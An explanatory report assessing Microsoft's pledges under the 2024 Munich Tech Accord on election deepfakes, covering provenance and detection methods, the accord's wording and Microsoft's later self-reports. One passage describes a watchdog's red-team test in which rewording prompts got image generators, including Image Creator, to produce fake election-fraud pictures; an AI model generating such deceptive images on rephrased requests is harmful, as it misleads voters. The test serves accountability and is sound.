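# Microsoft's Commitments Under the 2024 Munich Tech Accord on Election Deepfakes

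## What the accord asked of the companies that signed it

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections (also called the Munich Tech Accord or AI Elections Accord) is a voluntary agreement that 20 technology companies, including Microsoft, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. The companies promised to take eight steps, through the end of 2024, against AI-made audio, video and images that deceive voters. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a post on the day of the announcement with further pledges from the company.

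### The robocall and the Slovak recording

Press coverage of the signing repeatedly cited two fake recordings, the more recent from New Hampshire. On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went to likely Democratic voters. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, reconstructed the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. An acquaintance turned the script into audio the same day, for $150, using software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a local Democrat who was working to get Biden votes. The commission fined Kramer $6 million. ElevenLabs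 signed the accord less than four weeks after the calls.

The Slovak case is less clear. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the main pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly denied it, but Slovakia's pre-election "silence period" bars the media from discussing election developments, so their denials had few outlets. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost, and some newspapers wondered whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, consider that explanation too simple. They note that distrustful supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, had avoided pollsters, that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and that pro-Kremlin outlets had been active for more than a decade. Nobody has shown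 that the clip changed the result, but it did show that a fake can appear too late to be answered properly.

### How to trace one AI-made image

The companies' promises rely heavily on a few techniques for telling where a piece of media came from, for example whether a realistic picture of a candidate stuffing a ballot box was made with a commercial image generator.

An image generator can attach a record to the file stating that AI made the picture and which tool was used. The record also holds a hash, a short code computed from the picture. The company then signs the whole package cryptographically, so that changing the pixels or the record breaks the signature. The usual standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded, and the records are called Content Credentials. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that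 nothing has changed since, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe the signer. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report, that a valid signature does not prove that the content is true.

A forger can remove the record in a picture's metadata by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file with the same picture but no record. Uploading the picture to a platform that discards metadata has the same effect.

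This is why companies add an invisible watermark. The generator alters the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that a decoder can read and that survives the screenshot. A watermark has room for only a little data, so it typically carries a short identifier that points to a copy of the signed record on a server. The company can also store a fingerprint, a code computed from the general look of the picture, which still matches after small edits. A fingerprint puts nothing into the image, so the forger has nothing to remove. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how software recovers the record. The software decodes the watermark, fetches the stored record, uses the fingerprint to confirm that the record belongs to this picture (someone might have copied the watermark from another one), and checks the signature.

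Combining the three methods is more reliable than using any one alone, but it has limits. Fingerprint matches are approximate, and Young and colleagues would reserve them for manual forensic work. They also expect sophisticated attackers, such as states, to get past all three. A forger who uses an open-source model may leave no signal to detect.

The remaining method is a classifier, a model trained to tell AI-made media from authentic media by the traces that generators leave behind. Young and colleagues treat it as a last resort for media that the other methods have missed. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on images and videos from known generators, provided nobody has doctored the file to fool them. Detectors do much worse on political fakes that have circulated online. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on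 232 images and 173 videos, real and fake, from political incidents on social media. The best academic or government detector scored an AUC of 74.78% on images and 73.67% on videos. AUC is roughly the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, so guessing gives 50%, and the scores aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's accuracy figure. Paid tools did better but also struggled. This is partly because developers train detectors on clean laboratory data, while social media is full of small, compressed, re-edited files.

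### The definition and its limits

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is a short document that depends largely on its definition of Deceptive AI Election Content. The term covers convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The signatories conceded that no combination of tools "can fully mitigate" the risk from such content.

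The accord doesn't cover written text, such as a chatbot's written answer that gives the wrong polling date. Its eight commitments also don't cover "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools, although the accord acknowledges that these can do similar harm.

The accord covers only content that people create with a signatory's large public platforms or open foundation models, or spread on its large social or publishing platforms. It excludes research models and demos, as well as models meant primarily for business customers, on the ground that these "present different risks". Microsoft offers AI tools to the general public, but it also sells models to other companies through its cloud service, and the exclusion plausibly covers much of that business.

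### The eight commitments

The signatories undertook the following steps "through 2024":

1. Develop and implement technology to reduce the risks. This means supporting tools that identify realistic AI images or certify authentic content, continuing to invest in provenance for audio, video and images, and "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to the realistic output of models in scope.
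2. Assess the models in scope, to understand how people might abuse them for election deception and to improve the controls.
3. Seek to detect deceptive content on their own online platforms, where its makers intend it for the public and viewers could take it for real. Suggested means include detection software, reading the identifiers that other companies' generators attach, letting creators disclose AI use, and giving the public a way to report fakes.
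4. Seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect, consistently with free expression and safety. This may include publishing policies and adding context so that viewers know AI was involved. Platforms are to take care with satire, art, documentary, education and political speech.
5. Foster resilience across the industry by sharing best practices and "exploring pathways" to share tools and technical signals after incidents.
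6. Provide transparency to the public about how they deal with such content, for instance by publishing their policies or giving updates on provenance research.
7. Continue to engage with civil society organisations, academics and other experts around the world.
8. Support efforts to raise public awareness, for instance through education campaigns or open-source tools.

The accord's wording gives companies considerable discretion. A company "seeking to detect" fakes meets that commitment by making some effort, however many it misses. "Working toward attaching" a marker sets no deadline for attaching one, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide which output needs it. In the third commitment, every concrete measure follows the words "this might include", so a platform could comply with neither a reporting button nor a disclosure setting. The fourth applies only to content that a company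 detects, so a platform that detects little has few obligations under it.

The second commitment is firmer, since "assessing" a model is something a company either does or doesn't do. But no signatory has to publish what it finds. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank at New York University's law school, later graded the companies, its *Appendix* (2025) treated phrases such as "by sharing best practices" as binding and phrases such as "for instance" as non-binding, and held companies to a stricter standard on the first sort. ("Binding" is relative in an agreement that nobody can enforce.)

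Some of the accord's hedging is justified. With detectors as weak as the ones Lin and colleagues tested, no company could honestly promise to catch every fake, and an unqualified promise to remove fakes would also cover satire. But the accord could have included measures of effort, such as staff, spending or items reviewed, and it has none. It also has no reporting duty, metric, auditor or penalty. The sixth commitment comes closest to such a requirement, but a company could arguably satisfy it by putting a policy page online. One of the accord's seven stated goals is to make "collective efforts to evaluate and learn" from what happened, but none of the eight commitments sets up such an evaluation.

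### Who signed

The AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists the first 20 signatories, which include makers of AI models such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Stability AI, social platforms such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X, security firms, and the chip designer Arm. The press release says the commitments apply "where they are relevant for services each company provides". This condition makes sense for a chip designer, but it also gives the other signatories leeway.

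The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* gives a later total of 27 signatories. The additions were Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. The image generator Midjourney and the messaging service Telegram never joined. According to De Nadal and Jančárik, the Slovak clip seems to have circulated widely on Telegram.

Microsoft in effect signed the accord three times, because two companies it owns, LinkedIn and GitHub, also signed in their own names. LinkedIn, the professional network, was among the first 20 signatories, and GitHub, the code-hosting site, signed later. LinkedIn's signature is relevant to the third and fourth commitments because LinkedIn is the obvious place where Microsoft hosts posts by the public.

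### First reactions

Politicians at the launch were mostly encouraging. Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, saw in the discussion a willingness to use provenance and watermarks to help voters recognise deepfakes, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed the voluntary steps but said the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law.

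In *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, for NPR, Bond (2024) wrote that the accord "largely outlines initiatives that are already underway". It stops short of a ban. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the language "isn't quite as strong as one might have expected". Orey gave the companies some credit, since they have their own reasons for not wanting their tools to undermine elections, but said that people would be watching whether they followed through.

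Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the accord's loose wording in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024). He said each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and the accord was not trying to put everyone in a "straitjacket". He added that no one in the industry believed in playing "whack-a-mole" with everything that might mislead someone. This fairly answers a demand for one uniform rule on removals, but it fits less well with what Clegg told NPR, that fakes move quickly from one platform to the next and that defences are only as strong as the collective effort. If he is right about that, the platform with the loosest policy matters a great deal.

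The advocacy group Free Press wanted companies to rely on people more than technology. In *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), subtitled "More Empty Promises", its senior counsel Nora Benavidez said that companies make vague pledges every election cycle and then fail to fully deliver on them. She asked for human review, labelling and enforcement, with moderators who know the local language. Free Press had already counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped in the year to November 2023, while laying off more than 40,000 people between them. That count doesn't include Microsoft, so it supports distrust of the big social platforms more than of every signatory.

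Public Citizen, a consumer group, was friendlier. Its executive vice president, Lisa Gilbert, said in *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* that self-policing "will help, but it's not enough". She called on the companies to support laws against political deepfakes and to withhold text-to-video tools until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had unveiled a text-to-video tool the day before the signing.

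The Brennan Center (2024) conceded that robust follow-through "could make a real difference", but objected that outsiders would be unable to tell whether the companies had delivered it. Half of the signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and without reporting, no one could judge how well they had kept them. So the center asked each company to report monthly on the money and full-time staff it devoted to identifying AI-made material, the results of its risk assessments, how much AI-generated content it had removed and under which policy, how often it had blocked users from making election content, and how many moderators spoke the languages of the countries that were voting.

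## What Brad Smith promised on Microsoft's behalf

Microsoft's promises went beyond the accord on a few points. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), a post published on the day of the signing, Brad Smith pledged an annual report with data, an appeals process and a larger team to deal with deepfakes. Most of the post is an argument for the accord, and the company's own pledges are scattered through it. Some are precise enough for an outsider to check, but many aren't.

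### Smith's account of the problem

Smith begins by describing how cheap it has become to make convincing fakes. In 2023, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, in his own voice and with matching lip movements. Smith says that he struggles with French and knows only a few words of any other language, but that the videos would look genuine to someone who didn't know him.

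He then discusses fakes that had already reached the public: the New Hampshire robocall, several videos of Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, and a Russian state-sponsored effort that spliced fake audio into genuine news footage. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state-backed influence operations, had traced the Russian fakes. More than 65 countries were due to vote between March and the end of the year.

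All this shows that deepfakes were easy to make and that people were making them, but Smith offered no evidence on whether they were changing votes. By September he was more measured. *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (Smith, 2024), his written testimony to the US Senate, described AI interference so far that year as "less impactful than many had feared". Still, nobody could have known this in February, and a $20 price was a decent reason to prepare.

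Smith distinguishes companies whose tools can create deepfakes from companies whose services can spread them, and he says Microsoft is both. It hosts AI models on its Azure cloud service, makes synthetic voices, and offers image generators in Copilot, Bing and Microsoft Designer. It also runs LinkedIn and a gaming network. Smith presents this mostly as an advantage, because it lets the company see the whole problem. But it also means Microsoft sells some of the tools its safety teams have to worry about. Azure is the first service on his list, but he doesn't mention that the accord exempts models meant primarily for business customers.

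### Microsoft's part in making the accord

Smith says the main obstacle was that too few people were doing enough about deepfakes, even though by the end of 2023 everyone seemed to agree that something had to be done. He says this, along with the approaching elections, prompted the companies to work together.

Microsoft helped develop the text. Three days before the signing, a Washington Post story reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2024) credited the agreement to Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok. David Cuddy, a Microsoft spokesperson, provided the story's statement about the companies' joint work. O'Brien and Swenson also reported that the major platforms "helped broker" the deal. The Munich Security Conference calls itself the convener on its page about the AI Elections Accord.

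None of this shows that Microsoft led the effort or wrote any particular clause. But Microsoft helped develop the accord, so it shares responsibility for the loose wording, including the parts that its own pledges later exceeded.

### How the eight commitments fit together

Smith sorts the commitments into three groups, and he used the same grouping before the Senate in September.

Commitments 1 and 2 should make it harder to create deepfakes with legitimate tools. Smith calls part of this "safety by design", meaning that companies would keep attacking their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), block abusive prompts, use classifiers to catch misuse in advance, run automated tests and quickly ban abusers. This is stronger than the accord's text, which only requires companies to assess their models. But Smith doesn't promise that Microsoft will take any of these measures, assess any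 named model or publish what it finds. Commitment 2 is the only one of the eight for which the post includes nothing specific from Microsoft.

That is a serious gap, because a company's first chance to stop a fake is at the generator. A voice-cloning tool that blocked imitations of the president might have stopped the New Hampshire robocall, but Microsoft couldn't have stopped it by removing posts from LinkedIn or helping campaigns sign their own pictures.

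The rest of this group concerns provenance and watermarking. Smith compares this work to Microsoft's long fight against counterfeit software discs, in which the company used invisible physical watermarks. The comparison is limited. A buyer who knew that every genuine disc had a certain feature could distrust a disc without it, but a voter can't conclude much from missing Content Credentials as long as few genuine campaign videos carry them.

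Commitments 3 to 5 cover detection and response. Smith assumes that determined attackers will get around the controls on legitimate tools, so companies must also work together to find fakes and act on them. His model is the industry's work against child abuse and terrorist material, including the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which companies share hashes of known content. Political deepfakes fit this model less well. Later that year, in a reply to Senator Mark Warner, Microsoft (2024) explained that hash-sharing depends on clear, shared definitions of material likely to break every member's rules. The accord gives companies a shared definition of the content it targets, but lets each company decide what to do about it.

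Commitments 6 to 8 concern transparency and public resilience. Smith writes that, judging by recent elections in Finland and Taiwan, an informed public may be the best defence. He wants people to learn where to look for the C2PA mark. GZERO Media reported that he made a similar point at a panel in Munich the day after the signing, saying that the first step was to help people understand what the technology can do.

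### Microsoft's own pledges

The table lists what Smith promised for Microsoft itself, with the commitment that each pledge serves.

| Pledge | Commitment | Further than the accord? | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Content Credentials as a Service for candidates in March 2024, with a dedicated team | 1 | Yes: a date and staff | Yes, by the date |
| Use the AI for Good Lab and MTAC to detect deepfakes on the internet | 3 | Partly: the accord covers only a company's own platforms | No |
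| Have the Digital Crimes Unit invest in threat intelligence to catch AI-powered crime early | 3 | Partly: the accord has nothing on crime | No |
| Open a web page where candidates can report deepfakes of themselves | 3 | No: the accord suggests reporting by the public | Yes, immediately |
| Expand the Digital Safety Unit | 3 and 4 | Yes: dedicated staff | Barely: no headcount |
| Remove Deceptive AI Election Content from LinkedIn, the gaming network and other relevant services | 4 | Yes | Partly, by reporting a fake and waiting |
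| Publish a policy "promptly" | 4 and 6 | Slightly: the accord only suggests it | Yes, by the document |
| Create an appeals process that moves quickly | 4 | Yes | Yes, though "quickly" has no number |
| Share information about detected deepfakes, best practices and tools with other companies and NGOs | 5 | Slightly: the accord speaks of "exploring pathways" | Hardly, since sharing can be private |
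| Publish an annual transparency report with policies and data | 6 | Yes | Yes, by the document |
| Keep working with civil society and academics | 7 | No | No |
| Support public awareness campaigns with other companies and civil society groups | 8 | No | Loosely: more news "in the coming weeks" |

Content Credentials as a Service, which lets a campaign sign its own images and videos, is the only pledge with a calendar date. *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) had promised the same tool three months before the accord. It said the tool would arrive in the spring as a private preview, offered first to political campaigns, and announced a "Campaign Success Team" to advise campaigns on AI and security. The February post narrowed "spring" to March. The earlier announcement supports the complaint in NPR's coverage that the accord mostly described work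 already underway.

The reporting page also draws on the November announcement, in which Smith and Hutson said candidates should have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness and deceive voters. The page gave candidates a place to report such content, but Smith promised no deadline for a reply. The appeals process was only for users who thought Microsoft had wrongly removed their content, so a candidate whose report Microsoft rejected had no promised way to challenge the decision.

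The removal pledge is the clearest step beyond the accord. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out that companies "aren't committing to ban or remove deepfakes" under the accord. Smith wrote that free expression should not protect such content and that Microsoft would "act quickly to remove and ban" it. He added "consistent with our policies and practices", which made the pledge hard to assess at the time because Microsoft had not yet published the policy.

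Smith defended this position in Munich on two grounds. At the signing press conference, he said that free expression doesn't entitle anyone to put words in another person's mouth "in a way that deceives the public". Gizmodo objected that the US tradition of free speech gives people wide latitude to ridicule public figures, even with deepfakes. This is a good objection to a broad law, but the First Amendment restrains the government, so LinkedIn is free to set its own rules. At the panel, according to GZERO Media, Smith called deepfakes a form of "fraud" and compared them to theft, saying "Your voice belongs to you and you alone".

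The argument from theft is too broad because it would also condemn an obvious, clearly labelled parody that used someone's voice without permission but deceived nobody. The accord's definition requires deception, and platforms that signed it are supposed to safeguard satire. Smith's post doesn't mention satire, but he clearly didn't object to every synthetic voice. GZERO Media's *How to protect elections in the age of AI* (2024) records that he described an openly labelled AI video as one way for a candidate to speak, even from prison. He was alluding to Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan.

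Smith's staffing pledge was to expand the Digital Safety Unit, which already handled content that harms children or promotes violent extremism and worked around the clock to remove material from mass shootings. That experience is relevant because a fake released two days before a vote needs a fast response. The size and timing of the expansion are unclear. Smith wrote of "the launch of an expanded Digital Safety Unit", but *Safeguarding Democracy* (2024), a later EU Cyber Direct blog post in Microsoft's voice, says only that the company had "committed to expanding" it.

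The annual transparency report is probably the most valuable of the pledges. Smith promised that it would include data on how Microsoft was applying its policies. With figures on reports, removals and appeals, outsiders could have begun to judge several of the other pledges. But Smith didn't say which figures the report would contain or when the first one would appear. An annual report would also come too late to help during most of that year's campaigns, which is one reason the Brennan Center's request for monthly reporting was more demanding.

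### The limits Smith acknowledged

At the Munich panel, which GZERO Media produced in partnership with Microsoft, Smith said he didn't think it was possible to solve the problem completely. GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’* quotes him as saying the accord's aim was to "manage this new reality in a way that will make a difference".

In the post, Smith concedes that provenance "is not sufficient by itself" because bad actors can strip the data, and he recommends watermarks and fingerprints as backups. He also expects well-resourced states to invest in their own tools, which don't have to add any of these signals. Microsoft was mostly relying on detection against such states, and its detection pledges are among the hardest to check.

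Finally, Smith writes that it wouldn't be proper for technology companies to protect elections by themselves, even if they could, since "no one elected any tech executive or company to lead any country". He calls the rule of law the ultimate protection and asks elected leaders for new legislation. Microsoft had already backed one bill in November 2023, when Smith and Hutson endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. This bipartisan US Senate proposal would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. The bill would have set a rule for American campaigns, but foreign intelligence services have little reason to obey it. Smith wanted governments to act together against attacks by states, but he didn't say what they should agree on.

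## What Microsoft reported doing, pledge by pledge

Microsoft gave four main accounts of its work under the accord. Around May 2024, it answered nine questions from Senator Mark Warner. Smith testified to the Senate's intelligence committee on 18 September. The same month, Microsoft contributed an entry to a progress update on the AI Elections Accord website, and the entry mostly repeated Smith's figures. In January 2025, Matthew Masterson (2025), the company's director of information integrity, emailed the Brennan Center, which was about to assess the signatories.

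All four are self-reports. The table sets them against Smith's pledges of February 2024.

| Pledge | What Microsoft reported | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials as a Service, in March 2024 | A pilot for campaigns in the US and EU, election authorities and some newsrooms | One named user; no total |
| Detect deepfakes on the internet | A model that judges whether images and videos are synthetic | Size of the training set |
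| Early detection of AI-powered crime | Help from the Digital Crimes Unit "when appropriate" | No case named |
| Reporting page for candidates | A portal, open since February 2024 | The page itself; no count of reports |
| Expanded Digital Safety Unit | No mention | None |
| Remove deceptive content | A ban, and general moderation | No count of removals |
| Publish a policy | A ban on deceptive AI election content | A quotation from the policy |
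| Appeals process | No mention | None |
| Share information and tools | Help for TrueMedia, a detection nonprofit | TrueMedia's public service |
| Annual transparency report with data | No mention | None |
| Work with civil society | Grants, most of them with OpenAI | Results for each recipient |
| Public awareness | Training, advertisements and a quiz | Attendance and reach; no measure of learning |

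Microsoft had most to report on provenance and public awareness, and least on enforcement.

### Marking AI-made images

Microsoft told Warner that it attached Content Credentials to all images from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot, and from the image tools it sells to developers through Azure OpenAI. Azure OpenAI is mainly a business service, so including it arguably went further than the accord required. Outsiders can test the claim by making an image and running it through Microsoft's public checking tool, Content Integrity Check. According to Smith, by September the company was testing a Word feature that shows an image's credentials when a reader right-clicks it.

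Warner had also asked whether Microsoft's licence terms require other companies to keep such markers when they build its technology into their own products. Microsoft didn't answer that question. A developer who uses Azure OpenAI controls what reaches the final user and could discard the metadata.

Microsoft also makes synthetic voices, but none of the four accounts mentions a marker for them, even though the New Hampshire fake was a phone call. The accounts also don't mention the invisible watermarks that Smith had recommended as a backup.

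### An outside test of Image Creator

Labelling a deceptive picture doesn't stop anyone from making it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested how readily the image generators Microsoft's Image Creator, Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and DreamStudio would produce election disinformation.

In February 2024, its researchers tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on each tool. Half asked for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in compromising situations, and half for apparent evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. They began with a plain request, then tried five times to get around the safeguards, for instance by describing a candidate instead of naming him. They recorded a failure if the image matched the prompt and at least two of three researchers found it realistic and potentially misleading.

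Image Creator blocked every image of a candidate, but it failed on 75% of the voting prompts, the worst result of the four tools tested. It produced pictures of ballots in a dumpster and of election workers damaging voting machines. Its overall failure rate was 38%, compared with 65% for Midjourney and 28% for ChatGPT Plus.

The test took place in the month of the signing, so it shows Microsoft's starting point, not how well it followed through. It was also small, and a few of the prompts describe ordinary events, such as hundreds of people queuing to vote. Still, the gap between the two halves fits what Microsoft later told Warner. The company said it had guardrails against deceptive content "about candidates for office" but didn't mention fake evidence of fraud.

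The accord has the same gap, since its definition does not cover an image of a dumpster full of ballots. But Image Creator's rules already prohibited deceptive content about election integrity, so Microsoft was failing to enforce its own rule.

Microsoft later gave some information about its safeguards in its *Report March 2025* (2025), a filing under the EU's voluntary code on disinformation that covers the second half of 2024. For Bing, it listed election-related red-teaming and risk assessments, blocklists, classifiers and limits on what the AI features would generate about elections. The list is relevant to commitment 2, on which Smith had promised nothing specific, but it includes no failure rates to compare with the center's.

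### The Content Integrity pilot

In March 2024, Smith had promised a signing service for "political candidates around the world". Microsoft described a pilot to Warner that was open to political campaigns in the US and the EU, and to election authorities and selected news organisations more widely. The pilot did not cover campaigns in India and Mexico, which both voted that spring, although Microsoft gave briefings in both countries.

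It isn't clear whether Microsoft met the March date. Smith told the Senate that the company had announced the pilot in April, but the announcement's title, "Expanding our Content Integrity tools", suggests that some version already existed.

The pilot had two main parts. A web tool let participants add Content Credentials to existing images, video and audio. A phone app, which Microsoft built with the provenance company Truepic, signed material as the user captured it. The app is stronger because its record begins at capture. With the web tool, viewers have to trust that the campaign didn't alter the file before signing it.

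None of the four accounts gives figures for how many campaigns took part or how many files they signed. Masterson named one user, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, and called this the first time a chief election official had used Content Credentials to show voters that information came from his office. Fontes's use of the tool is a real but modest result, given that Smith had offered it to candidates worldwide.

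### Detecting deepfakes

In February, Smith promised that the AI for Good Lab and MTAC would help "detect deepfakes on the internet". In September, he described the narrower job of assessing whether abusive content is synthetic, which is useful but requires someone to find the suspicious content first.

The lab had built a detection model for images and video and trained it on about 200,000 examples of AI-made and real content. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), who all work at the lab, reported that the lab's detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-made images. That figure covers only still images. The detectors that Lin and colleagues tested did much worse on political fakes from social media, so 95% is probably too optimistic for the material that matters most in an election.

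MTAC's work is easier to check because the centre publishes reports on named operations. But the most widely seen Russian fakes that Smith described to the Senate were videos staged with actors. One, which seemed to show Kamala Harris supporters assaulting a Trump supporter, received at least five million impressions. The accord doesn't cover staged footage, and AI detectors can't identify it as fake.

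Microsoft also gave classifiers, tools, staff time and data to TrueMedia, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni founded to offer free deepfake detection. TrueMedia opened its service to media organisations in April 2024 and to the public in September, according to GeekWire. In *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), TrueMedia reported that it had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. It didn't say how many were fake, or how much Microsoft's help contributed.

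TrueMedia closed the service in January 2025. GeekWire reported that Etzioni cited the cost of running it as one reason and said the expected "tsunami of disinformation" had not arrived. TrueMedia published its detection models and code in *Open source release* (2025), and researchers at Georgetown University later took over development and planned to bring the service back that year.

### LinkedIn's labels

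According to Microsoft, LinkedIn began putting a small "Cr" icon on images and videos with C2PA metadata on 15 May 2024. The icon appears on both authentic and AI-made content and leads to details of where the item came from. Masterson called LinkedIn the first major platform to display Content Credentials. In the AI Elections Accord update, TikTok claimed to be the first social media platform to begin implementing them, also in May 2024.

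The labels don't help when someone has stripped the metadata. LinkedIn has another safeguard, but Microsoft described it to Warner mainly as a way to tell real profile photos from AI-generated faces. That helps against fake accounts, which are a different problem from doctored videos of real candidates.

### The policy and the reporting portal

Microsoft published a policy, and the part it quoted to Warner bans creating or spreading deceptive AI election content, in wording close to the accord's definition. GitHub also moved to prohibit synthetic-media projects designed for disinformation, while allowing research on detection.

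The reporting portal was narrower than Microsoft's first description suggested. In February, Smith wrote that it would help candidates "aid with the global detection of deepfakes", but Microsoft told Warner it was for deepfakes "present on Microsoft platforms". Candidates and their campaigns could report fakes of the candidate, and ordinary users could report false information about how, when or where to vote. By September, Smith was describing it as a service for candidates in a "national or federal election".

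A candidate for mayor apparently couldn't use it, nor could a presidential candidate whose voice appeared in a robocall or on Telegram. The limit is reasonable because Microsoft can't remove content from other companies' services.

### A shared database

Warner asked whether the company would commit to a common database of violating content. Microsoft described existing schemes, such as those for child abuse and terrorist material, but did not commit to a database for election deepfakes. It had recently donated its matching technology, PhotoDNA, to StopNCII, a UK-based service for victims of non-consensual intimate imagery.

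Microsoft makes a fair point that hash-sharing schemes need shared definitions, because political fakes are harder to classify. But it also noted that each member decides how to handle a matching file, so companies could share hashes of election deepfakes without agreeing on when to remove them.

Some sharing took place on a smaller scale. Microsoft reported that LinkedIn set up a special intake process for the 2024 French parliamentary elections under the EU code's rapid response system.

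### Training for campaigns

Microsoft ran training sessions on deepfakes for parties, campaigns and election officials, including at both US party conventions, as it announced in *Combatting AI Deepfakes* (2024). Microsoft has given inconsistent figures for these sessions.

| Account | Sessions | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Warner, about May 2024 (forecast up to the US election) | Hundreds | Across four continents | Nearly 1,000 |
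| Smith's testimony, September 2024 | More than 150 | 23 | More than 4,700 |
| Masterson's email, January 2025 | Hundreds | 20+ | Over 3,000 |
| EU filing, March 2025 (all of 2024) | Nearly 200 | 25 | Over 4,300 |

The full-year figure in the EU filing, "over three thousand" people, is lower than the 4,700 Smith gave in September, even though a running total can't fall and the numbers of sessions and countries went up. "Over three thousand" is technically true of 4,700, but it would be an odd description. Perhaps Smith counted people at public events whom his colleagues later left out. Microsoft didn't explain the difference in any of these accounts.

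Even the lowest figure is three times the forecast, so the programme was probably substantial. But the exact numbers are unreliable, and attendance doesn't measure whether a campaign responded better to a fake afterwards.

### "Check. Recheck. Vote."

Microsoft's public campaign, "Check. Recheck. Vote.", urged people to be wary of deepfakes and pointed them to official voting information. It began in all 27 EU countries before the June 2024 European elections and continued in France, the UK and the US.

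Smith said in September that the campaigns outside the US had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements". The first figure is about two-thirds of the population of the EU and the UK, including children, so it may well count some people more than once. Fewer than 1% of the people reached engaged with the material.

For the US, Masterson reported more than 30 million impressions and more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit for every 1,500 impressions. An impression is one showing of a message, so one person can account for many. The visits are the best evidence here because they show people doing something the campaign asked of them. People may also have learned from a message without clicking on it, but neither Smith nor Masterson reported a survey or other measure of this.

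### The "Real or Not" quiz

The campaign also promoted an online quiz in which players see 15 pictures and guess which ones AI made. The quiz is the only part of the awareness work with detailed published results. Roca and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 people who played in the first eight days of August 2024, and found that the players were right 62% of the time.

That result is worse than it looks because about two-thirds of the pictures shown were AI-made, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

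People did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. They did worse than chance on real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object or area, which is a plausible way to doctor a political picture. The three hardest images were genuine. Only 12.6% of players correctly identified as real a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan in which the light and colours looked unnatural. If people learn only to be suspicious, they may start rejecting real photographs too.

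The results depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. Kellogg Insight reported that more than 50,000 participants in a separate online test correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real ones.

Roca and colleagues conclude that the public needs watermarks, Content Credentials and detection tools because people can't reliably spot fakes by eye. Their data support this well. But they didn't measure whether players improved, so the quiz doesn't show that Microsoft succeeded in teaching people to deal with fakes.

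### The grants

In May 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million fund for AI education. Masterson listed what the recipients had done:

- Older Adults Technology Services, part of the US seniors' organisation AARP, trained 93 partner organisations and made ten smaller grants in eight states.
- International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, trained election authorities from 26 countries, with about 40 more to follow in 2025.
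- The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, published ten case studies on synthetic media.
- C2PA prepared teaching materials and a website for release in February 2025.

Microsoft separately funded WITNESS, a human rights group, which trained journalists and fact-checkers before elections in Ghana, Georgia and Venezuela.

These are concrete results, and the recipients could confirm them. Some, including all of C2PA's new materials, came too late for the elections the accord was meant to protect. Masterson wrote that the seniors' group had circulated a guide among the 500,000 older adults it serves. Two months later, Microsoft made a stronger claim to the EU, saying that the grants had "reached" 500,000 older adults.

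### Appeals, removals and the annual report

None of the accounts includes the number of deepfakes that candidates reported, how quickly Microsoft replied, or how many items it removed, so readers can't tell from them whether the company enforced its policy. They also don't mention the appeals process or the annual transparency report that Smith had promised, and they give no headcount for the Digital Safety Unit.

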